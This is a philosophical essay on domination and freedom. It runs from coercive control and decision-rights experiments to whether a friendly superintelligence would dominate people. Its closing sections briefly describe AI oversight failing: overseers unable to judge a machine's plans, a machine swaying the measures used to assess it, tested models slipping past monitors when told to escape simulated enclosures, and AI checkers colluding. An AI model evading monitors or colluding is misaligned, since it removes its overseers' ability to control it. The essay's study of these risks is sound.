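A woman who lives with a man she fears can't avoid him by taking a longer way home. The sociologist Evan Stark popularized the term *coercive control* for a pattern of abuse in which one partner isolates, watches and regulates the other. He argued that its main harm is often the loss of liberty rather than the injuries. Physical violence may be rare in such a relationship, because a partner who remembers the last assault has a strong reason to obey.

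The newest EU figures cover several of the methods that make up this pattern. FRA's *EU-wide survey highlights scale of psychological, economic, and cyber violence against women*, published in March 2026, analyzes the second survey more fully.

| What an intimate partner did | Share of women |
|---|---|
| Psychological violence, including humiliation, jealousy, intimidation and control | 29.9% |
| Economic violence, such as not letting her work | 20.3% |
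| Monitoring or tracking her location | 10.2% |

The figure for economic violence comes only from places where interviewers asked additional questions. Psychological violence was frequent for 12.7%. These percentages don't measure how many women live under coercive control, because humiliation and jealousy can occur without it and the survey categories overlap. But a partner who stops a woman from working or controls the family's money takes away some of the options that Raz thinks an autonomous life needs, even if he never hits her.

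The survey also suggests that an assault often doesn't require the attacker to use all his strength. Women were almost twice as likely to have been raped through coercion or because they were unable to refuse as through overt physical force. It would be wrong to conclude that the men's strength played no part in those rapes. Someone who knows what a man can do, and perhaps what he has done before, may see no point in making him prove it. (Being unable to refuse can also have other causes, so the figure doesn't show how often fear was the reason.)

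Only 6.1% of women reported physical or sexual violence by a partner to the police, compared with 11.3% for violence by other people. Those who did not report it most often cited shame, self-blame, fear and a lack of trust in the police. A partner may therefore have little reason to expect punishment, even in a country with police, courts and clear laws against what he does.

Coercive control seems to be the strongest evidence that a power can rule someone's life while its holder isn't using it. Suppose a man hits his wife on three days of the year, and she spends the other 362 doing whatever she thinks will keep him calm. Counting only the assaults would miss most of what he has done to her life. But calling his power unused on the other days would be misleading, because she obeys him on those days knowing that he has hit her before and expecting him to do it again. If he also threatens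 her or tracks her phone, he is using the power in other ways. The example supports Garnett's claim that she is subject to her husband's will between the assaults, but it gives much less support to Oshana's claim about people whom the powerful really do leave alone.

### Paying to stay in charge

People may object to being in another person's power even when they have no violence to fear. Economists have tested something close to this by studying whether people will give up money to keep making a decision themselves. But someone might keep a decision because she expects to choose better than someone else would. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) describes an experiment designed to separate that reason from the value of control itself.

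One participant, the principal, can run a risky project herself or hand the decision to another participant, the agent. Whoever decides chooses one of two projects and pays for a level of effort from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance of success. The principal also states the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand over the decision. Later she states how much guaranteed money she would accept in place of various lotteries. She doesn't know that these lotteries reproduce the risks she chose earlier, but without any decision to keep or hand over.

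In one of the games, success pays the principal 220 points if she runs her preferred project and 190 if the agent runs his, while failure pays 100. Suppose she chooses an effort of 50, which gives her a 50% chance of success and costs her 25 points. If she keeps control, she ends up with either 195 or 75 points, an average of 135. Suppose also that she would hand over control only to an agent whose effort was at least 60. At that effort, she would have a 60% chance of 190 and a 40% chance of 100, an average of 154. If she values both options at their averages, she is asking for 19 extra points to give up control. A person who cared only about average winnings would hand over control to any agent whose effort was at least 39.

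Bartling and colleagues found that Swiss participants attached a value of this kind to control, averaging 27 points. They may have disliked having someone else decide for them, enjoyed deciding for someone else, or wanted to carry out their own decisions. To find out why, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment with students in France and Japan and varied the agent. Some principals faced another person, others faced a computer program that nobody else had a stake in, and a third group faced a program that made decisions on behalf of a person who only received the winnings. The analysis covered 274 principals, 142 in France and 132 in Japan.

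| Average value of keeping control, in points | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Against a person | 41.3 | 19.3 |
| Against a program acting for a person | 42.4 | 31.4 |
| Against a program alone | 36.5 | 40.9 |

If principals dislike having another person decide for them, they should value control more when the alternative is a person than when it is a program acting in a person's place. French participants valued control almost equally in both cases, and Japanese participants valued it slightly more when the alternative was a program. Because participants valued control even when the alternative was a program and nobody else was involved, Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the only significant motive was self-reliance, the desire to carry out one's own decision. The French value of 36.5 points was worth about 91 cents.

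Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018), in *Decision Rights*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in an experiment with 244 students in Cologne. In each pair, one student could bid for the right to pick a card that would determine both players' winnings. If the bid failed, the other player picked a card from a different box. In one version, the bidder's box held a single card, which always paid him the higher amount. Winning the right then stopped the other player from deciding his winnings, but gave him no choice to make and no influence over the other player's winnings. Neri and Rommeswinkel also measured each participant's dislike of risk, so that they could set aside bids made only to avoid uncertainty. They estimated that the right to decide was worth about 20% of the difference between the high and the low payment, beyond what it earned. Dislike of interference best explained the behaviour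 of between 56% and 77% of participants, depending on the analysis.

The experiments differ in too many ways for one to refute the other. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that their participants' desire to carry out a decision they had already made may have crowded out any desire for independence. In Cologne, people bid before they knew which card they wanted, so they had no such decision to carry out. Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, find in large samples from nine countries that a preference for making one's own choices is widespread but varies greatly in strength between countries. It seems safe to say that many people will pay something to decide for themselves, but not that they do so because they object to other people's power.

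Even the Cologne result is about a power that its holder uses, because the other player picks the card if the bid fails. A closer test of the republican view would let one player make every decision but give another player a button that could cancel any of them. The experimenters would guarantee, and tell both players, that nobody would press the button. If the first player still paid to have it removed, that would be some evidence that people object to an unused power for its own sake. Some players might pay only because they doubted the guarantee, which would be hard to rule out.

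An experiment of this kind couldn't include the tenant whose landlord secretly kept a key, because she can't bid for a key she doesn't know about. She also wouldn't tell an interviewer that she was afraid of him. A wife who trusts her husband completely might also report no fear and no change to her plans, even if the law would let him do as he liked with her. Christman could take the two women's answers as a sign that they govern their own lives, but Oshana would expect the same answers, because she never claimed that people always notice when they lack control.

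## Can a greater power be held without dominating anyone?

A tenant who finds out that her landlord has a spare key can change the lock, get a key to his house, rely on the courts to punish him if he comes in, make him agree to use the key only when she asks, or move out. She can also decide he is a decent man and stop worrying. People have tried the same remedies against husbands, employers and governments. Republicans accept most of them in the right circumstances but think that trusting in someone's decency is never enough, although most of us rely on it with our friends.

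### Removing a power or matching it

Changing the lock removes the landlord's power, just as abolishing slavery removes the master's. Removing the power is the most complete remedy, but it can have drawbacks or be impossible. A landlord with no key can't stop a burst pipe while the tenant is abroad, and nobody can take away the strong neighbour's strength without injuring him.

In 1996 Pettit used the word *antipower* for what people gain when institutions reduce the power some have over others without creating new power of the same sort. Turning slaves into masters would not count, because it would only change who dominates whom. Pettit says antipower is still a power, just as antimatter is still material. People who have it can insist on being left alone, which someone who has escaped interference only through luck, cunning or charm can't do.

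One source of antipower is having power of one's own. Pettit argues that if two people have some power over each other, each can punish the other for interfering, so neither can interfere with impunity and neither dominates the other. This would answer Schmidt's later argument about equally armed neighbours, but only where retaliation is likely. If a tenant has a key to her landlord's house, he may hesitate to use his key to her flat. But she might never find out that he had been there, and if she did, searching his house in return would do little to remedy the intrusion.

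Pettit's other measures protect the weak, regulate the strong, or give the weak new resources. An employee gains antipower from laws against assault, rules against unfair dismissal, and social security that makes losing the job less disastrous. Pettit notes that the only doctor in an area has power over anyone who might fall ill. Health insurance would spare patients from begging for treatment they can't afford, though they would still have only one doctor. He also expects these measures to reach a limit, since the police might eventually need powers so extensive that the police themselves would threaten people more than offenders do.

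### Punishment, control and exit

A law against trespass leaves the landlord able to enter the flat but makes it risky for him. Pettit compares laws that protect people to antibodies, which make someone immune just by being in her blood. The comparison overstates the law's reliability, because antibodies work without anyone having to report an infection. If the landlord comes in while the tenant is asleep and disturbs nothing, no court is likely to hear about it.

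The judge who could send the landlord to prison has a greater power than he does. On Pettit's 1996 account, she doesn't dominate him as long as the law settles when she may use that power and he can appeal if she abuses her discretion.

Another remedy is to let someone use a power, but only on terms set by the person subject to it. In Pettit's example, which Simpson retells, a drinker gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet, and she promises to return it no sooner than 24 hours after he asks. When she withholds the key during that time, she interferes with his choice but doesn't dominate him, because she is following his instructions.

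Suppose instead that she made him wait because he irritated her, or because she thought it would do him good. He would wait just as long, but on Pettit's theory she would now dominate him. The difference is that the drinker decided the original arrangement, and could have chosen twelve hours or kept the key. Pettit includes this in his definition of freedom, holding that an obstacle reduces a person's freedom only if it is not subject to that person's own will.

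But if only the friend's honesty makes her keep her promise to return the key, the drinker still depends on her character. He is safe mainly because he could break open the cabinet or buy a bottle elsewhere. If he had let her lock him in a clinic, he would need somebody else who could let him out. The tenant likewise depends on her landlord's character unless she can change the lock when he breaks their agreement.

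A tenant can end her landlord's power over her by moving out, and the prospect of losing her rent might make him careful long before she does. Pettit lists divorce and strikes among the ways the law lets people protect themselves. But an exit protects people only as far as they can afford to use it. If moving would cost the tenant £2,000, the landlord can make her life up to £2,000 worse before she has a reason to go. She also gains little by moving if every landlord in town keeps a spare key, and a right to leave next month doesn't protect her if he comes in tonight.

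### Relying on the holder's character

For Pettit, the landlord dominates his tenant even if he would never choose to go into the tenant's bedroom. Simpson calls the principle behind this the *Externally Controlled Will Requirement*: someone who could interfere with you avoids dominating you only if something outside their will controls it. Even a sincere belief that interfering would be wrong does not count as external control, since people sometimes act against their beliefs out of weakness or malice. Simpson points out that Pettit needs this requirement, because if inner restraint were enough for freedom, a kindly master's slave would be free.

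Pettit was a little more flexible in 1996. He wrote that a powerful man dominates people somewhat less if he accepts that they may challenge and rebuke him, perhaps because he lives by a code of honour, since they can quote his own principles against him. Merely having harmless inclinations, he thought, doesn't make a man any less dominating. This distinction is sensible, because a landlord who would be mortified by a reproach is safer than one who just isn't curious. But a rebuke restrains only people who care about it, so Pettit was already allowing good character to reduce domination.

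According to a note in Simpson's article, Pettit also makes an exception for an inner obstacle that disables someone, such as a phobia. Suppose the landlord is so afraid of lifts and stairwells that he would freeze before reaching the tenant's floor. He can't get to her bedroom, even though the obstacle is in his own mind. This only partly protects her, because he could still lend the key to his brother.

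### People who could not bring themselves to do it

Conscience can seem to disable people too. Harry Frankfurt describes a mother who decides, after careful thought, that she should give up her child for adoption. When the moment comes, she can't go through with it, though nobody is stopping her and she hasn't changed her mind about what would be best. Frankfurt thinks such limits help make people who they are. Bernard Williams described a related condition, *moral incapacity*, in which someone considers what an act would involve and concludes "I can't do that", although he has the strength and the opportunity. Unlike a phobia, this incapacity expresses his own reasons for refusing.

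Under the Can Do test, someone has the power to do harm if he would succeed were he to will it. The test seems to treat these two people differently. Frankfurt's mother decides to give up the child and fails, much as the landlord would fail on the stairs. Williams's man is unable to try, but he might well succeed if he did, so by this test he still has the power.

There is a good case against this verdict. We normally think of a power as something its holder can choose to use, and this man can't. Pettit already accepts that a fact about someone's mind can cancel a power, since he says a hospital visitor who doesn't know what a switch does is unable to interfere with the patient. He also says that external checks can work by putting interference "cognitively off the menu". If the fear of prison can do that, a decent upbringing surely can too. A moral incapacity may even protect people better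 than a phobia does, because a landlord who could not will the intrusion could not send his brother to do it either.

Luck (2024) argues in *Freedom, AI and God* that a person who cannot want certain things can still be an agent, since you are presumably incapable of wanting to torture an innocent child for fun and are still an agent.

On the other side, the man's moral incapacity doesn't make the person he could hurt any stronger or give her any other protector. His character might also change after a brain injury, a bereavement or years of hateful propaganda. Police forces can get worse too, but citizens can try to keep them honest, whereas the tenant can do very little to maintain her landlord's conscience. She also can't easily tell a man who could never bring himself to hurt her from one who just hasn't yet, though that problem concerns her evidence rather than his power.

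Someone who cannot harm people may also still be able to interfere with them. Luck, whose main subject is whether it would be so bad for a friendly, superintelligent AI to dominate people, considers a perfectly good God who could not want anything immoral. This God's character would never decay, but Luck finds that God would still dominate people by Pettit's standards, because they would have no control over interference for their own good. Similarly, a landlord with an excellent conscience might let himself in to throw away his tenant's cigarettes. His power over her would end only if he were unable to enter without her permission, whatever his reason.

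If a landlord really is incapable of that, it seems arbitrary to say that he has the power but a man with a phobia does not, since neither can do it as long as he stays as he is. But the exception would help very few slaves, because a master's power doesn't depend only on what he can bring himself to do. A master who could never sell a child still owns her, and if he dies in debt, his creditors may sell her.

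Most decent people could hurt others but are firmly resolved not to. Kolodny thinks subordination can be prevented if the powerful are "resolutely disposed to refrain" from using their power. Lovett and Pettit quote this phrase and reply that such a disposition does not prevent domination.

Their reply is harder to defend than it looks. The nasty neighbour has a 0.30 chance of turning hostile, and other people would then stop him with a probability of 0.97. Another man might be just as bad-tempered, with nobody to stop him, but have scruples that would hold him back with the same probability. With either man, your chance of being left alone is 0.991, and the chance of an attack once he turns hostile is 0.03. If "hostile" means angry, Pettit's P(Int if A & H) is the same for both.

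Lovett and Pettit could say that a man is hostile in the relevant sense only once he has decided to attack, when his scruples have failed but other people could still stop him. But the threat of prison also works mainly by keeping people from deciding to attack. Republicans who count deterrence as protection therefore need another reason to exclude conscience. The best one may be that a community can maintain its courts but not a particular man's scruples.

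### Who checks the people who check?

External checks usually consist of other people. An officer who protects a woman from her neighbour could attack her himself, so an inspector supervises the officer, and a judge supervises the inspector. Suppose each has a 1 in 10 chance of being willing to let an assault go unpunished. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three are willing is 1 in 1,000. If all three belong to a political faction that despises her, the chance may be close to 1 in 10. Adding more supervisors would still leave the last one controlled only by self-restraint.

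Pettit proposes that the authorities check one another, so that none goes unchecked, and that the people as a whole check them all. Kolodny objects that if the people wanted to harm someone, they could stop checking the state and let it attack her. Pettit answers that people who have a joint plan to do something don't thereby have a joint plan to stop. For example, drivers jointly follow the rules of the road without having a joint plan to abandon them.

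This is a good answer to the fear of a conspiracy. But a check can also lapse without any plan, if enough people separately stop bothering. Lovett and Pettit themselves describe apathetic democracies in which too few citizens would protest against abuses of power. If officials in such a country mistreat someone, she is at their mercy because her fellow citizens don't care enough, and adding another institution can't help if nobody cares enough to operate it.

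Simpson concludes that freedom depends on *civic virtue*, the willingness of citizens and leaders to play their part fairly and not to wrong one another. He bases this on his argument that any group could turn on one of its members, but the problem of supervising the supervisors supports the same conclusion. He argues that social disapproval cannot be relied on to protect people automatically. It stops some thieves but few murderers, so somebody still has to choose to impose a penalty.

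Simpson uses Skinner's contrast between Hume, who thought good government depends on strong institutions, and Machiavelli and Montesquieu, who thought it depends more on the spirit of rulers and citizens. Simpson thinks Pettit's demand for external control puts him on Hume's side, against the republican tradition he wants to revive.

If other citizens' virtue can help make us free, it may seem that a kind master's virtue could free his slave. Simpson can accept this, because he sympathizes with the view that slavery is wrong mainly because it subordinates people. A republican might answer that the slave depends on one man and could lose everything if that man's temper changed, whereas a citizen is in similar danger only if a great many people change at once. That seems right, though Carter and Kramer could describe the same difference as a lower probability of interference for the citizen.

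### Parents and surgeons

Some powers can't be removed without abandoning the people subject to them. An infant needs somebody strong enough to lift him and to stop him from crawling into the fire, and taking this power from his parents would only give it to other adults. He can't match it, set terms for its use, complain about it or leave. Unlike the villagers, who benefit when the gentle giant leaves them alone, the infant needs his parents to use their power every day, often while he screams.

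Lovett and Pettit report that republicans disagree about who must control a power to keep it from dominating anyone. Some say the person subject to the power must control it, directly or indirectly, in which case every infant seems to live under domination. Others say suitable laws, or people who take that person's side, can control it instead. Pettit seemed to hold this second, more hopeful view in 1996, when he wrote that parents dominate their children where there is no culture of children's rights and no adequate protection against abuse.

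The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that child-rearing as we know it dominates children, partly because parents have such extensive power and partly because the standards for becoming and remaining a parent are so low. She thinks eliminating this domination would destroy too much of what is valuable in raising children, so republicans should try to minimise it. Weekly inspections of every home, for instance, would prevent some abuse but would spoil family life and give inspectors a new power over parents and children. It would probably be better to make sure that each child regularly sees teachers, doctors and relatives who would notice if something was wrong, though a baby would still be alone with his parents most nights.

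The surgeon's patient is almost as helpless as an infant for about an hour, but he can prepare for it. He can agree to have his appendix out and refuse everything else, much as the drinker decided how his friend should use the key. But unlike the drinker, who can ask for his key back, the patient can't say anything until he wakes up. Pettit also holds that a relationship can involve domination even if both people agreed to it at the start. The patient's consent is therefore not enough, and something else has to hold the surgeon to the agreement while the patient is asleep.

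Her licence does this to some extent. If she did something to him without his consent, a court could convict her of assault and a medical board could end her career. As with the landlord, this deters her only if somebody is likely to find out, and a patient who wakes up sore and drowsy may not know what happened. He therefore depends heavily on the anaesthetist and the nurses, who can see where she cuts, object, fetch help and give evidence.

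Witnesses do not always protect a patient. Mary Schloendorff said that several of the staff knew she had refused an operation, and that it went ahead anyway. Witnesses protect a patient only if they know what the patient agreed to, think it matters, and are willing to contradict the surgeon. Hospitals can help by having someone read out the agreed procedure before the first cut, and by protecting nurses who object.

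Even with all these checks, the surgeon could kill her patient with one movement before anyone could stop her. The stranger on the pavement could kill him almost as quickly, and neither would be likely to get away with it. The surgeon could more easily get away with a smaller harm. She could close the wound a little carelessly because she wants to go home, and perhaps nobody else in the room would notice. The hospital could ask a second surgeon to watch every stitch, but the patient would then be relying on the second surgeon to speak up. At some point he has to rely on somebody's conscience, and a republican who thinks only external control can prevent domination has to say that the patient is dominated to that extent.

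## Would a far more capable AI system make people unfree if it never harmed them?

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that a superintelligence, a machine that far surpasses human thinking in almost every field, would make people unfree even if it never harmed anyone, because they would have no protection from it. A patient also has to rely on his surgeon's conscience, but nurses can see where she cuts and courts can punish her.

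When he wrote, many computer scientists thought the prospect of such a machine was silly. AI systems have improved quickly since then. The Remote Labor Index gives them real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best system met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The AI company Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The question is now less hypothetical, although Claude Fable 5.2 still fails most of the projects and is not a superintelligence.

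### Why friendliness might not be enough

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if computers took control and we were lucky, they might keep us as pets. Many people who worry about this have worked on the Friendly AI problem, which is how to make sure that a superintelligence would care about human welfare. Sparrow thinks that solving this problem would leave people unfree, because the pets of kind owners are still pets. His argument applies Pettit's 1997 definition of domination to a machine:

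1. An agent dominates people to the extent that it can interfere in their choices without having to take account of their interests as they see them.
2. A superintelligence could interfere in human choices.
3. It could also defeat any human attempt to limit its power, so nothing would force it to take account of people's interests.
4. It would therefore dominate people, whether or not it was friendly.
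5. People under domination are unfree.

The third step is the most doubtful, but Sparrow takes it from the people he is criticising. If they thought humans could keep a superintelligence under control, they would have much less reason to worry about whether it was friendly.

Sparrow argues that a friendly machine that interfered only in people's interests would be like a benevolent dictator, who is still a dictator. Even when power is used for people's good, he argues, they are free only if they could resist it.

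Sparrow sees some merit in the idea that a superintelligence could ask people what they wanted and then carry out their decisions, as a civil service does for a parliament. But he points out that if a democratic government fails to convince its citizens, they can check its power and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, even if it listened as patiently as any government.

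Designers might instead try to build a machine that would never want to harm people. Sparrow thinks this would not be enough either, because the machine could still harm them if it wanted to. People would be free only if it *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence and is not sure that a machine with that limit would count as an agent. Fixing its motives permanently would also be risky, because it might be wrong about what people's interests are.

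This gives inner restraint more weight than republicans usually give it, although some already make an exception for a man whose phobia disables him. A tenant can do very little to maintain her landlord's conscience, but designers can do more to maintain a machine's good character. They choose how to train it, can test it in thousands of situations, and can retrain it if it behaves badly. If this worked reliably, the machine's good character would be partly under external control. At present it doesn't. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the company's efforts to shape its models' character often affect them only in a narrow range of situations. And if the third step of the argument is right, people would lose the ability to retrain the machine once it became a superintelligence.

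Sparrow also applies Pettit's eyeball test, arguing that people could hardly look into a superintelligence's security cameras and feel like its equals. He expects them to pander to it in case it turned against them, much as dogs and cats try to please whoever feeds them.

That seems right about a moody machine. But if a machine's friendliness did not depend on how people treated it, they would have no more reason to pander to it than to a neighbour whose temper nothing could affect. Sparrow could answer that people would never be sure the machine was like this, but those who measure freedom by how likely interference is can factor in that doubt too.

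Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, people should reconsider whether to research AI at all. He allows that it might sometimes be right to agree to become a machine's pets, but only if the benefits were spectacular.

### A perfectly good God

Luck explains why it matters whether Sparrow is right about the best case. Most people board planes even though a crash would kill them, because they will probably arrive safely. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived, they could refuse to board without considering the odds of a crash. Sparrow's argument implies that building a superintelligence is like boarding that plane.

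Luck tests the argument by applying it to God. Slightly simplified, his version of it runs:

1. People should want to be free.
2. Anyone who should want to be free should not want anything to dominate them.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate people.
4. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The same argument applies to God as the philosopher Richard Swinburne describes him. This God is all-powerful, knows which actions are best, and is free of any irrational influence that might stop him from choosing them. People couldn't overthrow him or meet him as equals, so he would dominate them for the same reasons as the superintelligence. Anyone who accepts the argument about the superintelligence therefore seems to have to hope that God does not exist. Luck thinks this should trouble people who would like God to exist, including those who don't believe he does.

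A republican could accept the result. Someone who thinks a perfect master is still a master has no obvious reason to make an exception for God. Pettit may be less sure, since Luck quotes his remark that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the republic he describes.

Luck prefers to reject the first premise. He imagines a future in which luxury has corrupted humanity, and people decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. They destroy or dominate all other sentient life unless their superintelligence can act against human interests, in which case it stops them. Luck thinks the future in which it stops them is better, even though the machine dominates people in it. He concludes that people should want to be *optimally* rather than *maximally* free, which means having as much freedom as they can while something is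 still able to stop them when stopping them is right.

He doesn't deny that people would lose freedom under such a machine, but he thinks this loss wouldn't make the machine's existence bad if it were the right kind of agent. He isn't confident that a real superintelligence would be.

His example may not show that freedom should give way. In the first future, humanity has unchecked power over everyone else in the universe, and uses it. A republican who wants to reduce domination everywhere can therefore prefer the second future, for much the same reason she wants police in a town with a violent gang.

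A harder case for her would be a machine that overrides people only for their own good. Suppose a man understands that he will die without an operation and refuses it, and the machine has it done anyway. Luck says the good done by interfering must be weighed against the freedom it takes away, so he could argue that a wise machine would respect the refusal. But the patient would keep the final say over his body only as long as the machine thought he should.

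Even a superintelligence that cared nothing for people might leave them alone. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that a vast difference in strength does not by itself guarantee catastrophe. It begins with a machine that humans can punish, then considers cases where humans are in a weaker position. In the next case, the machine is too powerful to punish but has to compete with rivals for what humans produce. The paper then removes the rivals and, in the bleakest case, also the machine's long-term stake in humanity's future.

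Humans control only the machine they can punish. If the other machines held back, it would be because they stood to gain from it, as when a farmer keeps his cows alive for next year's milk. That restraint could save humans from extinction, but a republican would point out that humans, like the cows, would still not be free.

### Whose will would it be?

For Pettit, only an agent can dominate anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an agent, in this sense, has a general ability to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires. If an AI system lacks that ability, Sparrow's argument fails at the first step.

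In *Rule by Automation* (2022), Sparks and Jayaram go further and argue that automated systems can make people freer. Their example is a law that lets police officers search anyone they reasonably suspect of a crime. Because "reasonable" is vague and courts often defer to the officer, people on the street depend on the officer's judgement, even if the officer means well. An automated system that applied a fixed rule would have no moods or will, and nobody could improve their chances by being polite to it. If the system were transparent enough, people would also know the rule in advance.

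In a footnote, Sparks and Jayaram make an exception for very advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, which they considered remote from their concerns. It is less remote now that AI agents can complete freelance projects, choosing between ways of reaching a goal and changing their plans when something goes wrong. Whether such an agent has desires like a person's is a difficult question, but republicans may not need to answer it, since Pettit counts states and companies as agents that can dominate people even though they have no feelings.

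It may be more useful to ask whose decision would have to change for the harm to happen. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to control its patients' drug drips. The system has never harmed anybody, but it could give any patient a fatal dose before a nurse noticed.

| What would lead to a fatal dose | Who or what has the power to harm the patient |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer orders it, and the system obeys | The manufacturer |
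| The system refuses such orders but could form the aim itself | The system, if it counts as an agent |
| A sensor fails | Nobody, though the patient is in danger |

A system that usually obeys its manufacturer might also be able to form aims of its own, so both the system and the manufacturer could have the power to harm a patient. Making the system refuse harmful orders would reduce the manufacturer's power over patients but leave them more dependent on the system's own dispositions.

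A hospital's far more capable AI system would not by itself take away a patient's authority over his body, any more than a neighbour's strength does, as long as the law still requires his consent. But if a new law let the hospital follow the system's recommendation when a competent patient refused it, he would lose some of that authority, even if the system never recommended anything he did not want.

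Many AI systems in use today are mainly tools. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, algorithms in some warehouses set people's workloads and can cut their hours or dismiss them, and workers typically cannot contest these decisions. Some philosophers would say the system itself dominates the workers. On Pettit's view, the employer dominates them through the algorithm.

Sparks and Jayaram accept that a bank's loan software may merely transmit the bankers' will, but argue that even then a general rule set in advance is better than a banker who decides each case as he pleases. They think an automated system can avoid transmitting its makers' will only if citizens can contest its decisions and have equal influence, through their representatives, over how it works. It should also consider only factors that everyone can accept.

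But removing the official's will can also give more power to whoever gives the orders. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) points out that officials who object and judges who block orders protect people from tyranny by slowing a government down.

Suppose a minister needs 100 police officers to carry out an unjust order, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. An obedient AI system that replaced them would carry out the order every time. Citizens would then depend much more on the minister, though no longer on the moods of individual officers.

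Sparks and Jayaram also admit to some unease about being judged by a machine. People can criticise it, but it makes little sense to resent or try to shame it. Pettit thought in 1996 that a powerful man who can be shamed dominates people a little less, so this unease has some basis in republican theory.

If powerful AI systems are instruments, it matters who commissions them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that states seeking more international influence will commission the most powerful systems and demand that they serve those states' interests rather than humanity's. Such a system could be friendly to the government that commissioned it and still be dangerous to everyone else.

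### Companies that run the systems

Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that technology companies already dominate people through the algorithms that choose their adverts and social media posts. One of his examples is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because he fears that adverts for rings will appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour because of something he can't control.

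An experiment at Facebook made users' news feeds more positive or more negative, and the users' own posts changed in the same direction. Hamilton argues that companies could influence people in such ways whenever they liked, without having to answer for it. People who delete their accounts are still exposed, because other users help elect the politicians who govern them.

Not all of this is domination in Pettit's sense. An advert that accidentally spoils a surprise, like a neighbour who lets the secret slip, does not remove, replace or misrepresent an option. Showing someone sad posts is also different from lying to them, although hiding posts to give a false impression of what others think could count as misrepresentation.

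Hamilton's clearer example is Victor Miller, who used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor. OpenAI cut off his access to ChatGPT to end the campaign. That may have been sensible, but it meant a private company decided whether a candidate could run.

Hamilton wants companies to explain their recommendations and give users more control over them. He also wants institutions that operate across borders, since a company based in one country can affect elections in another.

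A company that ran people's personal AI advisers could influence them more directly. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, the philosopher Benjamin Lang discusses AI advisers that would help users decide by their own standards, without preaching a fixed creed such as Stoicism. Matthieu Queloz replied in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025) that adviser and user would not have equal power. Lang's *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025) quotes a passage in which Queloz imagines an adviser telling a user that his present view is an outlier because he felt differently on 132 earlier occasions. The adviser may be wrong, but the user will find it hard to dispute what it remembers.

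Lang thinks that strong evidence *should* be hard to resist. If 30 friends and relatives all told you the same thing, you would have good reason to listen. He adds that a properly designed adviser would take in information only from its user, so others could steer it only through the basic assumptions about logic, evidence and personal change that it needs to work. He agrees with Queloz that preventing domination should come before helping people fulfil their aspirations, but he treats how to make companies follow his design as a separate question.

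For a republican, that is the main question. If the company could alter the adviser overnight, users would depend on the company's restraint even if it never made a change. The comparison with friends also fails, because thirty friends have separate memories and can contradict one another. If the adviser reported 132 occasions when there had been only 90, the false count would probably go unnoticed because the user could not check it.

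### A veto that nobody knows when to use

The same difficulty could affect governments. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that political theories have always assumed *cognitive comparability*, meaning that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. He imagines a superintelligence with a limited public role, such as checking whether countries keep to a treaty. The constitution lets human institutions suspend, replace or dissolve it, and it at least tries to do its job. Rost argues that it would still dominate people, because a formal right to override it is not enough if nobody can use that right in practice.

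Rost compares a superintelligence with a central bank. Legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor and choose a successor. If the bank explains itself badly, they can still replace its leaders, so one check works when another fails. But all these checks depend on the legislators' ability to judge how well the bank is doing. Rost argues that if they could not judge what a superintelligence was doing, the checks on it would fail together.

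Suppose a panel of doctors can veto any treatment that a hospital's AI system proposes, and the system always obeys a veto. If the doctors recognise only 5% of harmful plans, they will stop only those, despite having complete legal authority. In Pettit's notation, P(Int if A & H) would be 0.95. More panels would help only if they did not all miss the same plans.

Rost distinguishes two reasons why overseers might fail to understand a machine. They may lack the tools to see how it reached a decision, which better engineering might fix. Or they may be unable to follow its reasoning even when they can see all of it, and he thinks this would be permanent.

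People often judge work they couldn't do themselves. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can compare surgeons by their patients' survival rates. Rost considers this kind of judgement the most promising route to legitimate authority for such a machine, but he worries that the machine could influence the measures people used to assess it.

Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presents a proof by the company's models of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. It comes with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs, so mathematicians can confirm a proof that none of them had found. Rost's argument therefore seems weaker in mathematics than in medicine or politics, because Lean can check that a conclusion follows from its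 premises, but no program can check in the same way that a treatment is what the patient would have wanted.

Oversight appears to be getting harder in practice. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent ones were more likely to get past a monitor that could see only their actions. Because the models were following instructions, this is evidence of their capabilities rather than their inclinations, but capabilities are what worry a republican.

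### Could copies of one model form a team?

Rost suggests that several superintelligent systems with different aims might check one another. This would be like having an inspector watch a police officer, and it would fail if the two colluded.

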